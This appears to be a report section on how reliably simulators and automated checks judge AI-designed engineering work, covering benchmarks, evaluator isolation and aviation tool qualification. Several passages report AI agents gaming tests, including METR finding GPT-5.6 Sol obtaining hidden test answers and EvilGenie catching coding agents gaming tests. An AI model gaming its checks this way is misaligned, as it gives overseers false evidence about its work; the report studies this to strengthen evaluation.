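Random errors in an evaluator's scores make the winning design look better than it is, even when the evaluator has no gap to exploit. If a simulator whose errors have a standard deviation of 5% scores 1,000 equally strong designs, the best-scoring one will typically look about 16% stronger than it is. Luck also affects whole searches. *Frontier-Eng* (2026), a benchmark of 47 engineering optimisation tasks, ranked GPT-5.4 against eight other models. GPT-5.4's average rank was 5.68 in one full run and 3.54 in a second, which moved it from the lower part of the table to the top. The published ranking uses the second run.

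In *RRSI*, Xia, Han and colleagues (2026) measured how far a search can fit its evaluator. They were searching for a better harness, the program that gives a language model its instructions, tools and memory. An unrestrained search raised the score on 120 legal tasks from 89.4 to 92.8, but raised the average on three other sets of office tasks only from 39.7 to 40.3. One competing method produced a harness with 730 words of mandatory instructions that restated how the legal tasks would be graded. The instructions named no particular task, so a check for copied answers would have found nothing.

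The figure of one in 1,000 therefore applies to the ordinary bad designs on which it was measured, and may not hold for the unusual ones a search produces. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of programs that judge robots' behaviour, describes the same problem with failure detectors. Their statistical guarantees hold for a fixed robot controller but weaken once training optimises the controller against the detector.

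### Engineering designs scored by simulation

The EngDesign benchmark scores language models' engineering designs by checking them with a simulator or test program. Its 101 tasks cover nine fields, including robotics, control, structures and analog circuits. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Engineering AGI*, collected the tasks from graduate students and researchers, each with a reference design that meets all the requirements. To pass, a model's design must also meet every requirement.

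OpenAI's o3 had the best result, 34.4%, followed by o4-mini-high with 34.0%. o3 passed 63% of the time in robotics, but neither it nor any other model passed on any of the five analog circuits. When Guo and colleagues classified the failures of three models, computation errors made up at most 9%, while missing domain knowledge and violated constraints made up more than half.

The models could also revise their designs using the scores and simulation logs from earlier attempts. After ten rounds, o3 passed almost 60% of a subset of 71 tasks, but the analog circuits still failed.

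More recently, Xia and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 61 EngDesign tasks that need no commercial software. It passed 50.0%, or 54.9% after a search had improved its harness. These figures aren't comparable with o3's 34.4%, partly because the 61 tasks exclude the analog circuits, which all need commercial software. The 54.9% also comes from the same tasks that guided the search. The improved harness raised the score on *Frontier-Eng*, which the search had not used, from 17.7 to 22.0, so some of the gain seems to be general. But not all of the gain on EngDesign was better engineering, since passes rose from 122 to 128 out of 244 when the search added a hint about recovering from a recurring error with a folder name.

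### From the simulator to the real object

Passing a simulation verifies a design only under the conditions someone chose to simulate. The result is evidence about the real object only to the extent that the simulator is accurate for that design, and a search tends to choose designs for which the simulator is inaccurate.

One *Frontier-Eng* task is to charge a lithium-ion battery as fast as possible without overheating it or depositing metallic lithium inside it, which damages the cell. The benchmark's description claims that an agent can't improve its score without improving the physics of charging. This is true of the simulated physics, but the simulator is a simplified model with fixed parameters, and the fastest charging profile will run right up to the modelled limits. If a real cell starts to deposit lithium at a current 3% lower than the model predicts, the winning profile could damage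 it, while a slower profile with a worse score might not.

The benchmark has a second charging task with a more detailed battery model. Testing the first task's winner in that model would be easy, but the two models may leave out some of the same things, so charging a few real cells would be a better test.

A search can also exploit the choice of test conditions. *CADEngBench* (2026) tests computer models of mechanical parts by changing their dimensions. In one example, the program that generated a flange had wrongly tied two other dimensions to its radius. The model could be simulated at every setting, but at the smallest radius the stresses in the model and the reference differed by a factor of about three (3.43 against 1.15 megapascals). A test at a single radius could have missed the mistake.

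Averages can hide such failures even when the test covers them. A controller that scores 95 in three conditions and 10 in a fourth averages 74, which looks tolerable. For this reason, *SimuVerity* (2026), a benchmark for system models in the engineering program Simulink, scores some tasks by the worst condition, which would give this controller a 10.

### One agent, three measurements

The kernel search kept whatever scored well, so it could cheat without any intention to. Capable agents now also look for ways around a scoring program within a single task. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark built to detect this in programming tasks, found that OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both explicitly gamed the tests. With the machine models in an earlier section, by contrast, agents delivered poor fits without gaming anything.

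In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, reported a higher detected cheating rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than for any other public model it had tested with the same agent program. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the tests as over 100 coding tasks. METR uses them to estimate a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits faults in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In some cases, Sol obtained information about hidden tests or the expected answer.

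| Treatment of the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | – |

Estimates from the same runs differ by a factor of more than 20, depending on how METR treats the attempts in which it caught cheating. METR considers none of the three estimates robust. Other evidence, including benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, so the highest estimate is probably the most misleading. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. These were software tasks, but agents that design physical things also write and run software, so they have similar opportunities to cheat.

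### Keeping the evaluator out of reach

The most basic protection is to stop the agent and its candidates from altering the evaluator. In *Frontier-Eng*, the evaluator's files are read-only, and each candidate runs in a temporary folder that holds only the files it may use. The benchmark takes the score from the evaluator's own output, so a candidate can't report a false one. Shared memory can still be a weak point, as Sakana found. It is safer to run the candidate in a separate process, save its output, and compare that with the correct answer after the process has ended. The evidence for isolation comes mostly from searches run without it, since none of these studies ran the same search with and without the barriers.

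Limiting an agent's permissions can protect reference solutions as well as the evaluator. An agent that designs a bracket needs to read the specification, write to one folder and call the simulator. It seldom needs access to the whole disk or the open internet. In Hamdi and colleagues' study, blocking access to the reference solutions was not enough, because agents could still download material from the earlier benchmark over the internet. Without internet access, an agent can't look up a manual, so someone has to supply a copy.

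Hidden test cases make it harder to fit a design to the test. Among the legal tasks, only those kept out of the search revealed how little the harness had improved. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* similarly measures gaming by scoring agents' programs on tasks the agents can't see. But if the search receives the hidden score after every round, it will start to fit those tests too. Designers should therefore use hidden tests only to score the finished design. If it fails and the search resumes, they need new tests for the next one.

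A second evaluator can be very effective if it fails on different designs from the first. In the earlier example, about ten bad candidates passed for every good one. If a second check independently misses one bad design in 1,000, about 0.01 bad designs pass both checks for every good one, so a design that passes both is good 99% of the time. If the second check shares the first one's gaps and catches only half of the ten, a passing design is good one time in six. The second check should therefore be of a different kind, such as a hand calculation alongside a finite element model, or the separate verification that AlphaEvolve's circuit had to pass.

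Language models can serve as second evaluators to help decide which designs to test next, since they cost little to run and can read any design. Lange and colleagues used three this way, tuning them to spot faulty kernels, and they were right 82%, 80% and 73% of the time on small test sets. If a model that is right 80% of the time judged the eleven passing candidates, it would on average approve two of the ten bad ones, and it would approve the good one four times out of five. A candidate it approved would have about a 29% chance of being good, which is far too low for accepting a design.

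Two language models may disagree when grading the same work. In *MechFoundry* (2026), one panel of Claude Fable 5.1 sessions and another of GPT-6 Astra sessions graded the same engineering simulations. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between 0.19 and 0.25, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If there were two equally common grades, a kappa of 0.25 would mean the panels agreed 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. No engineer graded the simulations, so it is unknown which panel was more accurate.

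*SimuVerity* compared its automatic evaluator with two experts, who independently rated 30 of the generated models. Their rankings closely matched the evaluator's, which is good evidence that the evaluator is reliable for ordinary candidates. A search that optimised against the evaluator for thousands of rounds would need a new comparison with expert ratings, using the designs that search produced.

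Finally, someone should inspect any result that looks too good, as main_horse did. Comparing it with a physical limit often helps. If a processor's memory delivers 3 terabytes per second, reading 3 gigabytes takes at least a millisecond, so a kernel that claims to process that much data from memory in a tenth of a millisecond can't have read it all. Xia and colleagues screened every candidate, using a language model that read each proposed change before scoring and could reject it for containing details of the test tasks. In one run it rejected one of 38 candidates outright, so it's hard to say how much the screening contributed. A random sample of ordinary-looking successes needs inspecting too, because a false pass that is 30% faster looks just like a real improvement.

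## What aviation requires before a tool's output is relied on

After a design search, someone has to decide whether to trust the evaluator or repeat its checks by other means. Aircraft manufacturers follow a formal procedure to make the same decision about every code generator and test program they use. How much evidence they need before relying on a tool depends on what could go wrong if its output were incorrect and nobody noticed.

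Software on an aircraft normally follows DO-178C, a standard that the American body RTCA published in 2011 together with DO-330, a companion standard on tools. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), accepts both as one way to comply with its regulations, though neither is law. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) gives the details, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has closely matching guidance.

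A tool that eliminates, reduces or automates a step required by DO-178C needs qualification unless engineers verify everything it produces. LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications* quotes the standard's aim for qualification, which is that the tool should give at least as much confidence as the process it replaces.

### Three criteria and five levels

DO-178C grades software from level A, where a failure could cause a crash, to level D, where the effects would be minor. A tool's qualification level (TQL) depends on this grade and on the kind of error the tool could cause. TQL-1 is the strictest.

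| What the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1: insert an error, because its output becomes part of the aircraft's software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2: miss an error, when its result also justifies dropping or reducing some other step | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3: miss an error, with no other step dropped | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

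*DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (Pothon, 2013) explains what the levels require. At TQL-5, the user writes down what they need the tool to do and shows that the installed tool does it, which they can do without data from the tool's developer. At TQL-4 and stricter levels, someone must also write requirements that describe every function of the tool and show that the tool meets them. Qualifying a tool that generates flight software takes about as much effort as developing the software itself.

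Criterion 2 exists because DO-178C relies on several checks in a row. If a code review and a set of tests each independently catch 90% of a certain kind of error, together they miss one error in 100. If a company drops the tests because an automated code review found nothing, one error in 10 gets through.

### One agent with two jobs

Suppose a company uses the same agent for two jobs on level A flight-control software. In the first job, the agent writes a function that turns the pilot's stick movements into commands for the elevator, the surface that pitches the aircraft up or down. The function becomes part of the aircraft's software, so an error the agent makes could end up there too. To use the function without verifying it, the company would have to qualify the agent at TQL-1. The company would almost certainly verify the function instead, with the same reviews and tests it uses for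 code written by a person. The agent would then need no qualification, but it would save only the time needed to write the function.

In the second job, the agent checks whether code written by a person follows the company's coding standard. It can only miss an error, so if its report replaces just that review, it needs TQL-5. If the agent also reports that no stick movement can cause a division by zero, and the company therefore skips its tests with extreme inputs, it needs TQL-4 because its report has also replaced a different check.

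Qualification therefore applies to one use of a tool and, according to Pothon, only to the specific system for which the manufacturer has declared that use. A vendor can supply evidence that helps many customers, but it can't sell an agent that is already qualified for all of them.

The company might want the agent to both write and review the same code. DO-330's supporting material allows a qualified tool to check the output of an unqualified one, but the user has to prevent a single error from affecting both tools. Separate development teams and different technical approaches help, and shared software libraries are a risk. An agent that reviews its own code with the same language model doesn't meet this condition, because it can misread a requirement the same way twice. Adding a second, different tool doesn't remove the need for qualification either, since Pothon writes that the company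 must assess each tool separately.

A small checker would be easier to qualify than the system whose results it checks. Wagner, Cofer and colleagues investigated for NASA whether a company could qualify a program that checks proof certificates instead of the complicated model checker that produces them (*Formal Methods Tool Qualification*, 2017). An AI agent could likewise search for proofs and have a qualified checker check them. Engineers would still have to review any requirement that the proof doesn't cover.

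### What a language model changes

A conventional code checker gives the same report every time it reads the same file, so its test results remain valid. A language model usually picks each piece of text partly at random, so it can pass a test once and fail it the next time. *DUCTILE* (Pradas-Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson, 2026), a study by Chalmers University of Technology and the engine-parts maker GKN Aerospace, calculates how many consecutive successes are needed to establish a given success rate. An agent with success rate p passes k independent runs with probability pᵏ. If it passes all k, values of p for which pᵏ is below 5% are implausible, so with 95% confidence p is at least 0.05^(1/k).

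| Consecutive passes | Success rate is at least |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 299 | 99% |

Pradas-Gómez and colleagues recommend 3 passes during development and at least 10 before deployment, with more for critical tasks. Ten is very few, because an agent that fails one run in five would still pass all ten about 11% of the time. Showing that an agent fails less than once in a million runs would take about three million passes, and the result would apply only to the tested task, instructions and tools.

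Always choosing the most likely text would remove most of the variation in a model's answers, but a slightly different wording of the request could still change the answer. A tool can also give the same wrong answer every time, as the Pentium did for some divisions.

Updates are a second difficulty. The FAA's guidance calls for an impact analysis whenever a qualified tool or its operating environment changes. The developer of an ordinary tool can list the functions that changed, and the user can retest them. If a supplier retrains a language model, nobody can list everything that now behaves differently, so the user has to repeat the whole evaluation. If the supplier doesn't announce the update, the user won't know to repeat the evaluation. Using a fixed version avoids these problems for as long as the supplier offers it, and running the model on the user's own computers avoids them altogether.

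Updates would also complicate one of the more gradual routes to qualification. Pothon describes how a company could first qualify a verification tool at TQL-5 while keeping its other checks. If those checks find no errors over a long period, the company can propose dropping them and use the tool's record as evidence for TQL-4. Each update to a language model would raise doubt about whether that record still applied.

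Specification is the hardest problem, because nobody can write requirements that describe every function of a general-purpose language model. This rules out TQL-4 and above under any ordinary reading of DO-330. TQL-5 looks more feasible because a user could specify a narrow task, such as finding variables that the code reads before setting them. The user would also have to analyse the tool's known problems, which for a language model include inventing facts and losing track of long documents. Both problems occurred while Pradas-Gómez and colleagues were developing their agent.

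They expect disagreement over whether to accept agents in certification work, and argue that people should judge an agent by its results on evaluated tasks instead of expecting it to be deterministic. This is reasonable if someone else will check the agent's output. It is much less convincing if the agent replaces a check on level A software, because the evaluation would have to cover rare situations that the evaluators may not think of.

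### Regulators' positions on machine learning

Regulators have mainly been working on AI in aviation products and operations, rather than on AI that engineers use in design work. EASA published its first regulatory proposal for AI on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act.

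EASA's first regulatory proposal on AI in aviation covers systems that learn from data and either assist people or work with them, according to *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (Aviación al Día, 2025). *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026, to apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a presentation by EASA's David Waller, lists "Trustworthy AI tools" as a separate strand of work for 2024–2027. That strand probably includes design agents.

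The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* favours starting with low-risk uses, and distinguishes systems that stay fixed after training from systems that keep learning in service. The roadmap is not a rule, so it gives manufacturers no new way to qualify an agent. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have a joint committee on machine learning, G-34/WG-114. Its main standard, ARP6983/ED-324, was still a draft in mid-2025.

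### Proving an aircraft structure by analysis

Tool qualification under DO-178C concerns software. For the structure of a large aircraft, the relevant US regulation is 14 CFR 25.307. Its current wording, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 25.307*, allows a manufacturer to rely on structural analysis only for the kind of structure on which "experience has shown this method to be reliable". The manufacturer must test any other kind. The structure must carry the limit load, the highest expected in service, without harmful permanent deformation, and the ultimate load, normally 1.5 times as high, without failing.

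The FAA's *Proof of Structure* (2014) accepts standard formulas where it is clear how the load travels through a structure. For complex structures, it treats finite element models as reliable only when full-scale tests have validated them. The amount of new testing required depends on how much the design differs from one that has already passed.

| Structure | Example | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
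| Nearly identical to a tested one | Same layout, with thicker parts for a heavier aircraft | Analysis supported by earlier tests |
| Similar to a tested one | Ribs at a different spacing | Analysis and limited further tests |
| New | A shape or material unlike anything tested | Analysis and new strength tests |

Designs from an agent that resizes parts within a tested layout might stay in the first row. An unusual shape found by a search would probably fall in the last row, even if an approved program calculated every stress. This is a good rule for automated design because searches readily exploit errors in a simulator. The FAA also tells manufacturers to investigate any disagreement between test and analysis, even if the structure survived the test. Norwegian Contractors tested full-scale sections of Sleipner A only after the base had sunk.

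Other industries have related standards, such as ISO 26262 for the electronics in road vehicles. It sets a tool's confidence level based on whether a fault in the tool could cause it to introduce or miss a safety-related error, and how likely the company is to notice. A code-writing agent whose programs all go through thorough checks could get the lowest level, which requires no qualification.

ASME V&V 10, a standard for simulations of solid structures, separates verification of the calculation from validation against experiments. Under NASA-STD-7009, developed after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, analysts rate a simulation's credibility on factors such as the source of its inputs and the uncertainty of its results. Both standards assess a particular model for a particular use, so the same evidence is needed whether a person or an AI agent built the model.

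### An agent that calls approved tools

Because a language model is so hard to qualify, a company may prefer to leave the calculations to software it already trusts and have an agent run that software. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues tried this on a realistic task at GKN Aerospace, the strength analysis of a structure at the rear of a jet engine. A neighbouring part had changed, so there were new loads to process. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, read the company's procedure, inspected the files and wrote a script that used the company's load-processing program.

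The new load data differed from the previous delivery in four ways.

| Change | Effect on an ordinary script |
|---|---|
| A different file format | The script needs a new reader |
| Imperial units instead of metric | Silent error |
| "Right" and "left" instead of "starboard" and "port" | A later finite element run fails |
| An instruction to multiply all forces in the x direction by 1.04 | Silent error |

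A force of 10,000 pounds is 44,482 newtons. A script that read pounds as newtons would use less than a quarter of the true load and make the part look much stronger than it is.

Two engineers tried the agent. One approved a seven-step plan and checked the files at the end, while the other asked for one step at a time. Both got the same correct result. The agent then did a longer version of the task, which included the finite element run, ten times on its own over a simulated connection to the computing server. A company expert checked the logs and results, and all ten runs passed. In another ten runs, the agent had instructions to stop if the data did not match the procedure, and it stopped every time.

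These perfect scores came after a lot of preparation. During development, the agent went to the wrong document because its tool descriptions were faulty, and the researchers had to add steps to the procedure that experienced engineers knew but had never written down. They also moved to larger Claude models to eliminate remaining errors. The ten runs therefore measure how repeatable the finished set-up is on a task it was prepared for. Even with ten passes, the statistical lower limit on its success rate is only 74%.

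Pradas-Gómez and colleagues also had a language model judge the runs, and it agreed with the expert every time. This is weak evidence for using such judges, because every run was correct and a judge that approved everything would have agreed just as often.

### Errors that approved tools let through

An approved program calculates correctly from whatever the agent gives it. If the agent enters a load in pounds where the program expects newtons, the program will use the wrong load without giving a warning. An interface that requires a unit with every number prevents some of these errors, but it will not catch a forgotten factor of 1.04.

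The agent can also choose the wrong tool, or the right tool with the wrong settings. In the GKN case, one document specified a setting for the computing server, and a second document that it referred to specified a different one. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues corrected such problems before the final runs and did not test how the agent handles contradictory documents, which are common in large companies.

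Finally, the agent can misread a correct output. Suppose the results list forces of 80 and −95 kilonewtons, where the sign gives the direction. An agent looking for the largest number would report 80, although the larger force is 95 kilonewtons.

The agent's script also needs checking, because it is new code that nobody has approved. If the script converts the units, that calculation happens outside the trusted program. Working out one value by hand is a good check. An x-force of 10,000 pounds in the original data should appear as 46,261 newtons in the processed file. A value of 44,482 means the script left out the factor of 1.04, and 10,400 means it left out the unit conversion.

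The supervising engineer has to keep making such checks even if the agent is nearly always right. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues admit they were tempted to accept the agent's output during development, especially once a second agent had approved it. They suggest occasionally planting errors in the agent's responses, as airports add images of fictitious weapons to baggage scans to keep screeners alert, but they haven't tested this. A company that tried it would need a reliable way to remove the planted errors afterwards.

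### A record that another engineer can repeat

An agent may take different steps each time it runs, but an engineer can rerun its calculation without the language model if the record includes the agent's scripts, the original inputs and the tool versions. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues therefore require every run to be either reproducible or recorded well enough to explain why a repeat gives a different result. The table combines their requirements with items that the earlier cases show to be necessary.

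| Record | Contents | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | Exact language model, settings, instructions, tools and procedures | To find out whether an update changed the result |
| Inputs | Original files with their source, revision and units | To start from the same data |
| Assumptions | Every value or choice missing from the request, and who supplied it | To question a rigid wall or a guessed material property |
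| Scripts and tool calls | The code and commands as they ran, in order | To repeat the calculation without the agent |
| Raw output | The tools' own files, including warnings | To check the agent's reading of the results |
| Residuals | Remaining errors, mesh comparisons and differences from measurements, with the permitted limits | To judge the accuracy of the answer |
| Failed attempts | Rejected runs and designs, and what changed after each one | To see how many tries it took to get a pass |
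| Approvals | Who approved which version, when, and what they checked | To know which checks a person really made |

Each file should also have a checksum, a short code that is calculated from the file's contents and changes if anyone alters them. Including the checksum in both the report and the approval would show whether they refer to the delivered file. This would prevent a mix-up like the one with the spring model, which still held its starting values.

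The record should include failed attempts, because a design that passed on the first try is better supported than one that passed after a thousand tries, and without the failures nobody can tell which happened. They are probably the easiest item to leave out, since they look like clutter once the agent has succeeded. The agent shouldn't be able to edit the record, for the same reason it shouldn't be able to edit its evaluator.

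### Automated pass/fail decisions

Some companies report that they already let AI approve designs. In March, SimScale (2026) announced that only 8% of the 350 engineering leaders it surveyed, or about 28, routinely let AI make autonomous pass/fail decisions at design gates, the points where a project needs approval to continue. But it said that 87% of the organisations surveyed "have the necessary governance in place" to do so.

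These are a vendor's figures, and the announcement doesn't define governance. A company could count a written policy as governance without ever measuring how often its AI approves a bad design. In aviation, even a program that only checks coding style needs written requirements and evidence that it meets them before it can replace a reviewer.
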